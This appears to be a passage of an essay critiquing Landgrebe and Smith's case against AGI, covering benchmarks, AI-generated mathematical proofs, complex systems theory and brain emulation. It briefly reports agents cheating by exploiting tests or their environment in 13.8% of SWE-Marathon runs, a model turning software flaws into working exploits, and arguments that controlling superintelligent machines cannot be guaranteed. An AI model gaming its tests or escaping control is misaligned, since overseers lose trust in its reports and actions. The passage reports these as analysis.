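The 2026 paper does contain a prediction that could provide such evidence. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail tests if testers keep the tasks out of the training data, continually replace them, and stop developers from optimising for them. They argue that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

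Taken literally, this prediction is already false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Most requests of that length that people type into a chatbot are therefore new, and models answer them. The prediction is more plausible if it is about new kinds of problem.

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail a test of reliability under changing conditions. This also conflicts with their confidence, in the same paper, that nobody can design such a test without it becoming a target for optimisation. If they are right about that, nobody can run the test they expect machines to fail.

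Researchers have run imperfect versions of this test. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100%. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from flaws of the previous three months, in case older ones had been in the training data, and Astra's score fell to 39%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Landgrebe and Smith would expect such drops, although the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Astra still succeeded in more than a third of cases, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

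ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation co-founded by François Chollet, tests adaptation more directly. A model has to play unfamiliar games without instructions, working out the rules and the aim as it plays. Astra scored 99.9%, using OpenAI's own software to connect it to the games. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. Greg Kamradt of the foundation said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

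FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take specialists days or longer. Astra scored 97.6% on this hardest tier. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has had access to many of the problems, which is a reason for caution about its own models' scores. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, so privileged access is unlikely to be the main explanation for the high scores.

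### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Landgrebe and Smith say their prediction is already obviously coming true, and cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. The Apple researchers tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

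The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy puzzles. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles were hard enough. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples of the river puzzle in training, and Landgrebe and Smith would give the same explanation.

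Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits. He also pointed out that six or more pairs of people cannot cross the river under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. When Lawsen asked the models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote it correctly.

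In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran both puzzles again. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, or 255 moves, even when they could work in stages. Output limits therefore only partly explain these failures.

The only result that holds up is that models from early 2025 made mistakes in long, repetitive calculations. This only weakly supports a prediction about new problems, because the Tower of Hanoi appears in many programming textbooks. The models failed at it because the solution was long, and many people would also lose their place in 255 moves.

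### Proofs that nobody had written

An open problem is a better test of novelty because it has no existing proof that could have leaked. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI stressed that the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant field.

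Many more results followed in the autumn. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes 372 that OpenAI released on 6 October. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released another the same day. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes OpenAI's result as slightly weaker, which suggests that its system had not simply copied Anthropic's proof.

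One of the 372 results, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, shows what can be new in such work. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It can be explained with a large number of clocks that have only an hour hand, and a list of rules such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". If all the rules can hold together, it is easy to set the clocks by choosing any hour for the first and following the rules from clock to clock. If even 1% of the rules are wrong, this method soon leads to contradictions. The conjecture implies that when the dials have enough hours, no efficient method can always tell a list in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1% can. This holds unless every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which few researchers believe.

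Proofs in this area often replace each choice, such as the hour on a clock, with a long string of 0s and 1s called a code. A good code lets someone test whether a string is genuine by looking at only a few of its digits. In the "long code", a choice among three options becomes eight digits, one for each of the strings 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The code for option 2 is 00110011, the second digit of each string in order.

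To test a code, a tester picks one of the eight short strings at random, changes each digit with a probability of 10%, and compares the code's entries for the old and new strings. In a genuine code, the two entries agree 90% of the time. In a false code that records whether each short string contains an odd number of 1s, they agree only about 76% of the time, so repeated tests would show that it is false.

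Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI's proof uses a completely new code with a strange recursive construction, rather than the long code or a later "short code". She called this "alien craziness", and still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Bill Gasarch (2026) recalls that in January he had expected the conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years.

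The new code is strong evidence against the idea that these systems can only repeat or lightly rearrange their training material. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that ChatGPT could respond only to prompts about the contents of that material. If that was true of ChatGPT then, it is not true of its successors. The proof also builds on earlier research, as human mathematicians' proofs do, though Moshkovitz complained that it cites the earlier results without explaining why they apply.

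It is harder to rule out that a particular idea came from someone else. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using language models to work on the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI announced its own proof. According to Smithsonian magazine, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its system, even through training. Scientific American (2026) said that the origins of AI's mathematical ideas are notoriously hard to trace. A list of solved problems also leaves out the ones the models failed to solve, so it shows what the models can do but not how reliably they can do it.

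### Fixed rules and open-ended work

Landgrebe and Smith can answer that mathematics, unlike social life, has fixed rules. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, so developers can let a model make huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that pass. No such program can check a reply to a heckler, and a joke that gets laughs tonight may not get them tomorrow. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore class even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a success of narrow AI.

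This is a serious answer, but it abandons the prediction as they stated it. New sequences of tokens are not the obstacle. The remaining claim is about situations where the rules keep changing or nobody can easily check the result.

Long jobs on a computer come closer to such situations than proofs do. An AI agent may have to plan its work, use several programs and recover from its own mistakes over many hours. OpenAI reports these results for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model:

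| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Database migration (OpenAI's own test) | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use, with partial credit) | 65.7% | 72.6% |

Astra does much worse here than on FrontierMath, though it improves on the earlier model in every row. Agents have failed more often on longer jobs. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) sets 20 software tasks on which an agent processes an average of 27 million tokens, roughly the length of 200 novels. The leading agents of June 2026 solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of the runs, the agents tried to cheat by exploiting the tests or their working environment.

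Small error rates matter more in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will finish a 100-step job 37% of the time, but a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. An agent has to notice and repair its own errors to complete long jobs reliably. Some agents now do this well enough for demanding work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that one tester used the model to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks.

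Landgrebe and Smith also cite failures in everyday use. They argue that AI-written code has high error rates and too often causes outages because the models do not account for how the parts of a large system fit together, and they give Amazon's outages of March 2026 as an example. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in presenting its models as capable, writes in its *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5.5 is still "far from substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers.

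In nearly all these tests, someone has set the goal in advance and can check the result, so the tests provide little evidence of how well AI would handle a playground or a heckler. A more relevant test would give an AI agent a job in which the customers, colleagues and rules change over many months, and compare its work with that of people who start the same job on the same day.

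## Does the argument prove too much?

Critics can also test the argument without waiting for such a trial, by checking whether the same reasoning would rule out something that plainly exists. If it would, the argument proves too much. Suppose someone in 1890 had argued that flying machines were impossible because anything heavier than air must fall. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so the reasoning had to contain a mistake, even if nobody could yet say where. To defend it, someone would have had to show that birds differ from machines in some relevant way, or deny that birds really fly.

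### Brains in a non-ergodic world

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that success on past data guarantees nothing about later performance, because data from human life never come from a fixed distribution. Brains face the same difficulty, because a brain has only what evolution built into it and what it has experienced, both of which come from the past. If non-ergodicity stopped everything from using past regularities in new situations, it would stop brains too, including that of the parrot that opened the fruit.

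The authors answer that brains respond to such processes without modelling them mathematically. In 2024 they argued that people can do this because they have always lived among overlapping, changing complex systems and have evolved to cope with them.

A device can control something without having a model of it. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's favourite example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. Nothing in the device forecasts the load on the engine. But the governor is a machine, and Simon points out in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that it is a logic system by the argument's own standards. If brains can cope without modelling their surroundings,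 perhaps machines can too.

Simon builds his criticism around what he calls the coping argument, which he traces to the authors' 2021 paper:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computer model.
2. People cope.
3. If brains are computers, people cope if and only if they have adequate and synoptic models of some of these systems, namely those in their environmental niche.
4. Therefore brains are not computers.

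He replies that "cope" could mean two things. It might mean doing as well as someone who had adequate and synoptic models. Such a person could say whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, which nobody can do, and could reliably beat the stock market, which most investors fail to do. People also offend their friends by accident and elect con men. Premise 2 is therefore false in this demanding sense.

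"Cope" might instead mean getting by as well as people do. Premise 2 is then true, but premise 3 loses its support, because people get by with rules of thumb and rough statistics, which computers can use too. Suppose a traveller packing for next month rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 1 point a day and that of getting soaked at 10. If it rains on three days in ten at that time of year, going without an umbrella averages 0.3 × 10 = 3 points a day, compared with 1 for carrying it, so the traveller should pack one. A simple program could give the same advice without forecasting the weather on any particular day.

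In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith replied that the coping argument was Simon's, not theirs. They agreed that it had a flaw and suggested that he fix it by dropping the idea that the brain is a computer. They also objected to the word "niche", writing that other animals have niches but people have an "objectifying intelligence" that they can apply to any subject, at any place and time. In the same passage they called premises 1 and 3 false. Rejecting premise 1 must be a slip, since it is almost the same as their own B2.

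Landgrebe and Smith have some grounds for saying the argument isn't theirs. Simon says that the exact wording is his, and the book's main argument, from A1 to C, is about emulating the brain. But their 2021 paper applied something like premise 3 to machines. It ruled out even an insect-like robot, arguing that nobody can model the robot's surroundings.

Rapaport quotes a similar passage from the book and objects that people have to cope with the same world and do so with incomplete models. He asks why a machine could not do the same, unless people have some "mysterious, vitalistic ability". Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and do not claim that people have such an ability. Rapaport adds that incomplete models may even be necessary. He cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that anyone who took everything into account would be too overwhelmed by complexity to act.

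The objection succeeds against the claim that machines cannot cope because nobody can model their surroundings, but it does not answer everything the authors say about brains. Simon deliberately leaves out bodily coping, such as catching a ball, while the authors hold that such practical skills dominate human behaviour and are the basis of the rest of intelligence. A brain might also cope by a process that involves no modelling but that engineers cannot copy. To show that it does, the authors would have to rely on their argument about emulation, including B1.

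### Machines built without a model

B1, the premise that emulating a system requires a predictive model of it, gets much of its plausibility from the broader view that people can build reliable things only if they can model them. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith considered the objection that engineers often work by trial and error and test the results afterwards. They accepted that some devices may have been built this way, but held that every working device has, or could be given, a nearly exact model.

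This is already a concession that the model can come after the machine. Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine in 1712, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. Engineers knew something about steam and air pressure, but they improved the engine for more than a century without a theory of how efficient it could be. Rapaport also mentions steam engines and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers.

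Landgrebe and Smith conceded more in a 2024 reply. Schulz and Hastings had taken them to mean that every machine has a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour in any given situation. They denied this, citing tyre friction as a process with no mathematical model, and wrote that a machine needs a testing scheme, which need not be mathematical. Yet earlier in the reply they had written that engineers need a mathematical model that predicts an artefact's behaviour to build it to given requirements.

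Engineers do in fact have models of braking. The simplest gives the stopping distance of a car as

d = v²/(2μg),

where v is the speed, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ measures the grip between tyre and road. On dry asphalt μ is about 0.7, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) needs about 29 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on. Vehicle designers often use a more detailed equation known as the Magic Formula, which the Dutch engineer Hans Pacejka helped to develop. They usually find its constants by testing real tyres, without working them out from the physics of rubber.

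The authors presumably meant that nobody has a model derived from basic physics. But if a formula fitted to test data counts as a model, their example is wrong, and a network fitted to records of human behaviour could also count as one. If such a formula does not count, engineers make brakes that millions of people depend on without a model, and the broader view of engineering is false.

By Landgrebe's own account, the designers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, worked largely by trial and error. He compared designing deep neural networks to alchemy, because developers try different data and network structures until something works. He called AlphaFold very impressive but noted that it did worse on proteins from families in which nobody had yet determined a structure.

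Tyres are not strictly a counterexample to B1, because a tyre does not emulate anything. Landgrebe and Smith could give up the broader view of engineering and keep B1 for living things. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland (2024) accepts their case against AGI and makes a similar distinction between machines and living things. He writes that mathematical models have been most successful in designing machines, but that nobody can model even the most primitive organism, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact.

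B1 then depends on the authors' other reason, that computers can run only mathematical models. But training can produce such a model without anyone having one beforehand, as it did with the learned predictors of chaotic systems. After the 2024 statement, the authors can therefore defend only a weak form of B1, which developers can satisfy by training a program and testing it.

The authors could put more weight on testing, where a tyre and an AGI really do differ. A tyre company can list the conditions that matter, such as dry, wet and icy roads, and test its tyres in each. Nobody can list all the situations a generally intelligent machine would face, so no testing of it could be complete. But incomplete testing leaves people unsure whether the machine will always work, which is not a reason to think that nobody can build it.

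### A conclusion built into the definitions

Suppose a climber in 1950 defined an "unclimbable" mountain as one that nobody could ever climb, and then called Everest unclimbable because it was high, icy and stormy. Nobody could climb an unclimbable mountain, by definition. But height, ice and storms would not show that Everest met that definition, and two people reached the summit in 1953.

Rapaport suspects a similar mistake in the book, which in one passage describes complex systems in a way that makes B2 true almost by definition. He notes that the AI researchers Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque observed much the same thing. Simon finds the same difficulty with the opposite term, "logic system". The book's stricter definition of that term does not exclude three bodies moving under gravity, so Simon suggests reading it as any system that is not too complex to model adequately.

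Landgrebe and Smith can answer the charge of circularity by pointing to their definition of a complex system, which does not assume their conclusion. They count a system as complex if it has any one of seven properties, which include being chaotic and having an outside source of energy. A physicist can check for either of these before anyone tries to model the system.

But B2 then becomes a factual claim that evidence can count against. Weather forecasts and driverless taxis show how much people can achieve with models of complex systems. The authors can answer that these models are partial, or that the part someone has modelled is close to a logic system. Either answer may be right in a given case. But if they give one of these answers whenever a model succeeds, no success could count against B2, and "complex" would again mean "impossible to model".

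In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems include all organisms and "all of inanimate nature", and that mathematical models cannot capture their behaviour. Taken literally, this would rule out tide tables and eclipse predictions. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such predictions work, so they must mean that no model captures everything a natural system does. That is true even of a falling stone, which warms slightly and stirs the air, but we can still calculate when it will land. Similarly, a machine with general intelligence would not have to reproduce everything a brain does.

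### The dispute over the textbook

The authors base their account of complex systems on *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018), a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek. Rapaport quotes the same textbook against them. Thurner, Hanel and Klimek reject the view that complex systems are incomprehensible by nature, and write that such systems "are algorithmic".

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith replied that the textbook uses "algorithmic" in an unusual sense, for processes that run in nature and not in computers. They accepted that these processes follow laws, but wrote that people cannot work out the laws and state them in full.

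They are right that the word has a special meaning here. Thurner explained it to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems in New Mexico. One first updates the states of a system's parts, then the interactions between them, then the states again, and so on. If σ stands for the states and M for the interactions, we can write this as

σ(t + 1) = F(σ(t), M(t))

M(t + 1) = G(σ(t + 1), M(t)).

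Suppose two friends hold opinions of 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and their influence on each other is (10 − gap)/20, where the gap is the difference between their opinions. The gap is 6, so the influence is 0.2, and each friend moves 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points towards the other. Their opinions are now 3.2 and 6.8. The gap is now 3.6, which raises the influence to 0.32 for the next step.

A computer can easily run these rules, even though the interaction changes along with the opinions. The special meaning of "algorithmic" therefore does not put complex systems beyond computers. The hard part is finding F and G for a real system, and Thurner thinks data can help. His example is insurance records, which let researchers see, every six months or so, who in a health-care system is ill, who has seen a doctor and how each disease has progressed. He says that scientists can learn from a few observations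 of a complex system what kind of statistics to expect, and can then compute properties of the whole system. *Complexity Science*, a chapter from another textbook, likewise says that models of complex systems often consist of simple rules that a computer carries out.

Thurner and his two textbook co-authors do agree with Landgrebe and Smith about how difficult complex systems are. The Complexity Science Hub (2018), the Vienna institute where all three worked, quotes one of them, Hanel, as saying that complex systems do not behave like cannonballs or planets, and that researchers need new mathematical tools. McClintock (2019), in a review also titled *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems*, mentions the well-known difficulty of understanding such systems, "let alone predicting" them. He reports that Thurner and his colleagues regard the theory as far from complete and compare it to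 quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

That comparison was hopeful, because they added that physicists in the 1920s could tell that a full framework would arrive soon. The three may be too optimistic, but their textbook supports only what Rapaport calls the Epistemic Cannot, the claim that nobody yet knows how to model complex systems fully. Other mathematicians also treat the problem as open. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2025), in *From reductionism to realism*, propose a "holistic" mathematical modelling of complex biological systems, which Landgrebe and Smith think the human mind cannot achieve.

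### Building a machine and guaranteeing its behaviour

The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggests that the book's points about complexity are a weaker argument against AI than against AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The reviewer writes that people build things they don't understand all the time, but that intelligent systems are so complex that it will never be possible to formally guarantee their safety.

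There is good reason to treat building an intelligent machine differently from guaranteeing its safety. To build one, developers have to find a single program that does well enough in the situations it actually meets, but to guarantee its safety, they have to prove something about every situation it could meet, including those nobody has thought of. A learner that has seen only numbers below 100 may label 150 correctly, but nobody can prove from the training data that it will. Landgrebe and Smith are right that a small training error provides "no guarantee" of future performance whenever the data may shift, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the machine cannot perform well.

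The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects superintelligent machines and fears them, but he reaches a similar conclusion about controlling them. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he compares keeping such a machine under control permanently to building a perpetual motion machine, as Landgrebe and Smith do for AGI itself. He argues that guaranteeing control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, while the system changes its own code and hostile people interfere with it. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 10%.

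The reviewer's word "always" is too strong, as is "impossible" in the book, because the lack of a method today does not show that nobody will find one. Some limited guarantees are already possible. Engineers can put a small, simple program between an AI system and a lift, and prove that the program never sends the command to open the doors between floors, whatever the AI requests. The proof assumes that the sensors work, and it covers only the doors. People also trust surgeons and pilots without proof of how they will behave, relying on examinations, supervision and the power to dismiss them.

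This weaker claim does not justify the reassurance in Landgrebe and Smith's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. They tell readers not to fear a machine that could take over the world because nobody will ever build one. If people can build such a machine but cannot prove how it will behave, its complexity is a reason for caution.

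## Emulating the brain or matching its performance

Premise A2 is that engineers can produce human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. Critics answer that a machine could match human performance without copying how the brain works. Turing (1950) gave an early version of this answer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he also proposed the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

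Turing considered the objection that a digital computer might be unable to mimic a brain, because the nervous system varies continuously while the computer jumps from one definite state to another. A small error in estimating the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (The Brains Blog, 2022) points out that Turing flatly denied that nervous systems are digital computers. But he thought the difference would not help the interrogator in the imitation game.

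His example was the differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine. If someone asks it for the value of π, its answer will be slightly off, and no digital computer can predict exactly what it will be. But the computer can choose an answer at random, with probabilities such as these:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 55% | 19% | 6% |

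Suppose the analyser gives these five answers with the same probabilities as the computer. The probability that the two machines agree on any one occasion is then only 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.55² + 0.19² + 0.06², or about 37%. The interrogator would still find it very hard to tell them apart, because two such analysers would also agree only about 37% of the time.

Turing's reply works if the programmer can find the right frequencies, which is much harder for conversation than for π. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that after a few exchanges, a conversation could have taken more courses than there are stars in the galaxy, so nobody can collect the data to train a program on them. This objection would be decisive if the program had to store every course separately, but a program that has learned general patterns doesn't need to, just as a calculator doesn't need to store the answer to every sum.

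### The routes that the authors reject

A2 is narrower than Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI. They also count as an AGI any machine that handles the problems of the human world about as well as people do, and this part of the definition does not mention brains. Rapaport quotes another passage in which they call mastery of language "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI". By that standard, a machine that mastered language in any way would qualify. Their 2019 syllogism likewise required a machine to reproduce how people behave in dialogue, whatever went on inside it. They therefore need a reason to think that only an emulated brain could behave in these ways.

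They rule out software because, they argue, every AI program is a set of mathematical models, so the limits of modelling apply to every design. They also rule out devices that nobody has invented yet, which they class as logic systems too. They reject routes that do not rely on computers, such as the surgical enhancement of human brains. They don't count a partnership between people and machines as AGI, because the intelligence has to be the machine's own. They accept that people can create intelligence without mathematics, by having children.

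The reason they give for software does not support A2 independently. It assumes that a machine must run or model the processes of some complex system to cope. If that system is the brain, the reason already assumes A2. If it is the world around the machine, the reason becomes the coping argument, which the authors say is not their argument.

Turing suggested a way to avoid modelling an adult brain. Engineers would write a program for a child's mind and then educate it, trying changes and keeping those that helped. He compared the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Rapaport also mentions this approach, and quotes the authors' objection that a machine "does not learn anything" and only runs optimisation algorithms. He replies that people and animals might turn out to learn by running algorithms too.

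### Simulation, emulation and partial models

Rapaport distinguishes two ways one system can imitate another. If a person's behaviour is a function that turns inputs into outputs, a machine simulates the behaviour by computing the same function by any method. It emulates the behaviour by computing the function in the same way as the person, perhaps with the same steps and internal records. For example, suppose one pupil finds the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them in order. A second pupil simulates the first without emulating her if he notices that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and multiplies 50 by 101 to get 5,050.

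These are the ends of a spectrum, and it is unclear where the book's "emulation" belongs. Rapaport places it at the demanding end because the authors speak of mimicry. But they define emulation as one entity imitating another's behaviour, without mentioning inner steps, so their definition fits simulation at least as well.

Rapaport argues that most AI researchers need only simulation. There is no generic brain to copy, and human abilities vary widely. He credits his colleague Stuart Shapiro with the point that an AGI only has to perform within the human range. The book sometimes sets a much higher standard. According to one passage, explaining or predicting the relation between mind and body would require understanding all the cells that contribute to consciousness, and doing so for individual people rather than for people in general. Rapaport doubts that an AGI would require such knowledge.

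He adds that a model can be more useful because it leaves things out. A balloonist needs the temperature and pressure of the gas, and a list of every atom's position would only be a distraction. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The authors warn that a machine with an inadequate model of language may miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport replies that people sometimes do the same. He compares the authors to someone who says the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and no ladder is long enough, when a rocket would do.

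In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith replied that perfection plays no part in their argument, and it is true that none of their premises involves it. But in the same reply they wrote that nobody has any idea how to produce the emulation "at any level of exactness", which is hard to reconcile with their acceptance in 2023 that machines can partially emulate the mind. Rapaport's objection also still applies without the word "perfect", because he can ask why a partial model could never be good enough for a machine to cope. The fact that nobody knows how to build such a model today does not answer that question.

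### Copying one brain or producing another of its kind

Besides the coping argument, Simon attributes an "emulation argument" to the authors, again in his own wording. Renumbered, it runs:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computer model.
2. Our brains are such systems.
3. If our brains have no such model, no computer can emulate them faithfully enough for whole brain emulation.
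4. If no computer can emulate them that faithfully, our brains are not computers.
5. Therefore our brains are not computers.

Simon objects that "faithfully enough" has two meanings. At the token level, the program has to do what one particular person would do. He grants that this may be impossible when that person faces a hard choice with little to go on, so step 3 is true. But step 4 is then false, because a program could have human-level intelligence without making all of that person's choices. At the type level, the program only has to behave as a human would. Step 3 then fails, because the lack of a model that predicts one particular brain does not rule out a simulated brain that behaves as brains generally do.

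He points out that artificial neural networks are also hard to copy at the token level. If the copyist doesn't know all the parameters, the copy could have a slightly stronger link between two units, which could change a few critical decisions and lead to very different behaviour later. Failure to copy an individual is therefore not evidence against its being a computer.

A machine might still behave differently from any human being. Simon compares this with the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler that hip-hop producers used from the 1980s on. It moves each beat to the nearest point on a fixed grid. At 90 beats a minute, a grid of sixteenth notes has a point every 167 milliseconds, so a beat that a drummer plays 20 milliseconds late loses its delay. The machine cannot reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing, but what people make with it is still music. Anyone who denied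 this would have to show that the lost variations are what makes something music. Simon thinks the authors would likewise have to show that the differences between a machine and a person make the machine unintelligent.

The comparison shows a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that a machine can match human intelligence. Simon accepts that intelligence might depend on something no computer can reproduce. The authors' 2024 reply to him addresses his other objections but not the one about this gap.

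His distinction, together with Rapaport's, gives three readings of the word "emulate" in A2 and B1:

| What engineers must do | A2: Does an AGI require it? | B1: Does it require a model that predicts the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one person's brain | No, since an AGI need not be anyone in particular | Yes, one that predicts that person |
| Build a brain that works as human brains do | Only if no other design can cope as well | It needs a model of how brains typically behave, but not of what one brain will do |
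| Match human performance by any means | Yes, by the definition of AGI | Only in the weak sense in which a trained program is itself a model |

The argument works only if both premises are true on the same reading. If the goal is to copy one brain, B1 is plausible but A2 is false. If the goal is to match the brain's performance, A2 is true, but B1 then lets engineers obtain their model by training, so the argument depends on whether training can produce one that is good enough. The argument is strongest on the middle reading, provided it can be shown that no other design would work.

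### How faithful an emulation has to be

Advocates of brain emulation have set out different degrees of success. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, list these:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale |
| 1b. Complete scan | A detailed three-dimensional scan |
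| 2. Brain database | A record linking the scan to the parts list |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning |
| 5. Individual emulation | Closer resemblance to one brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as doing a human job |
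| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Survival of the original person |

The levels up to 2 are milestones on the way to an emulation. An AGI made this way would need to reach level 4, while level 5 is Simon's token level. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so even a level 5 emulation very probably could not reproduce a brain's future exactly. They suggest a "softer" standard, on which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise. The emulation would then do something that the original might have done.

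Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale, an emulation doesn't have to track the brain's details individually. Similarly, someone can emulate a computer's calculations by tracking the 0s and 1s without tracking the electric currents. Turbulence is their example of a system with no such cut-off, and they add that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if someone demonstrated that the brain has none either. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore support their claim that turbulence-like currents in the brain matter by showing that the brain lacks a cut-off. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite an experiment that could help Landgrebe and Smith, in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decisions. But one neuron can influence a decision even if a simple model of each neuron would be enough for emulation. Most participants at the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's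 report expected the necessary detail to lie somewhere between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part, later said in MIRI's *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014) that the report was not really a roadmap. He said it deals mainly with scanning the brain's structure and not with system identification, which means working out the rule a component follows from its inputs and outputs. This supports the authors' pessimism about emulation, but it counts against AGI only if A2 is true.

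### Definitions based on performance

Recent definitions of AGI mostly ignore how a machine works. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, drawn from a theory that psychologists developed from a century of mental testing, and give each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, but their scores across the ten abilities show how uneven a machine's performance can be. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing new long-term memories.

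A simple total can hide such a weakness. A machine with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth would score 90%, even if the tenth were forming new memories, without which a person would struggle to hold a job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being good enough in every area, and combines the scores in ways that can give weak areas more influence. One way is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which gives GPT-5 a score of 0.

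This standard is easier to meet than Landgrebe and Smith's in some respects. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and physical skills, so a machine could score 100% even if it couldn't open a piece of fruit, as a parrot can. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the standard excludes acting independently and does not specify whether performing when prompted is enough. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore accept a perfect score and still deny that the machine copes as well as people do.

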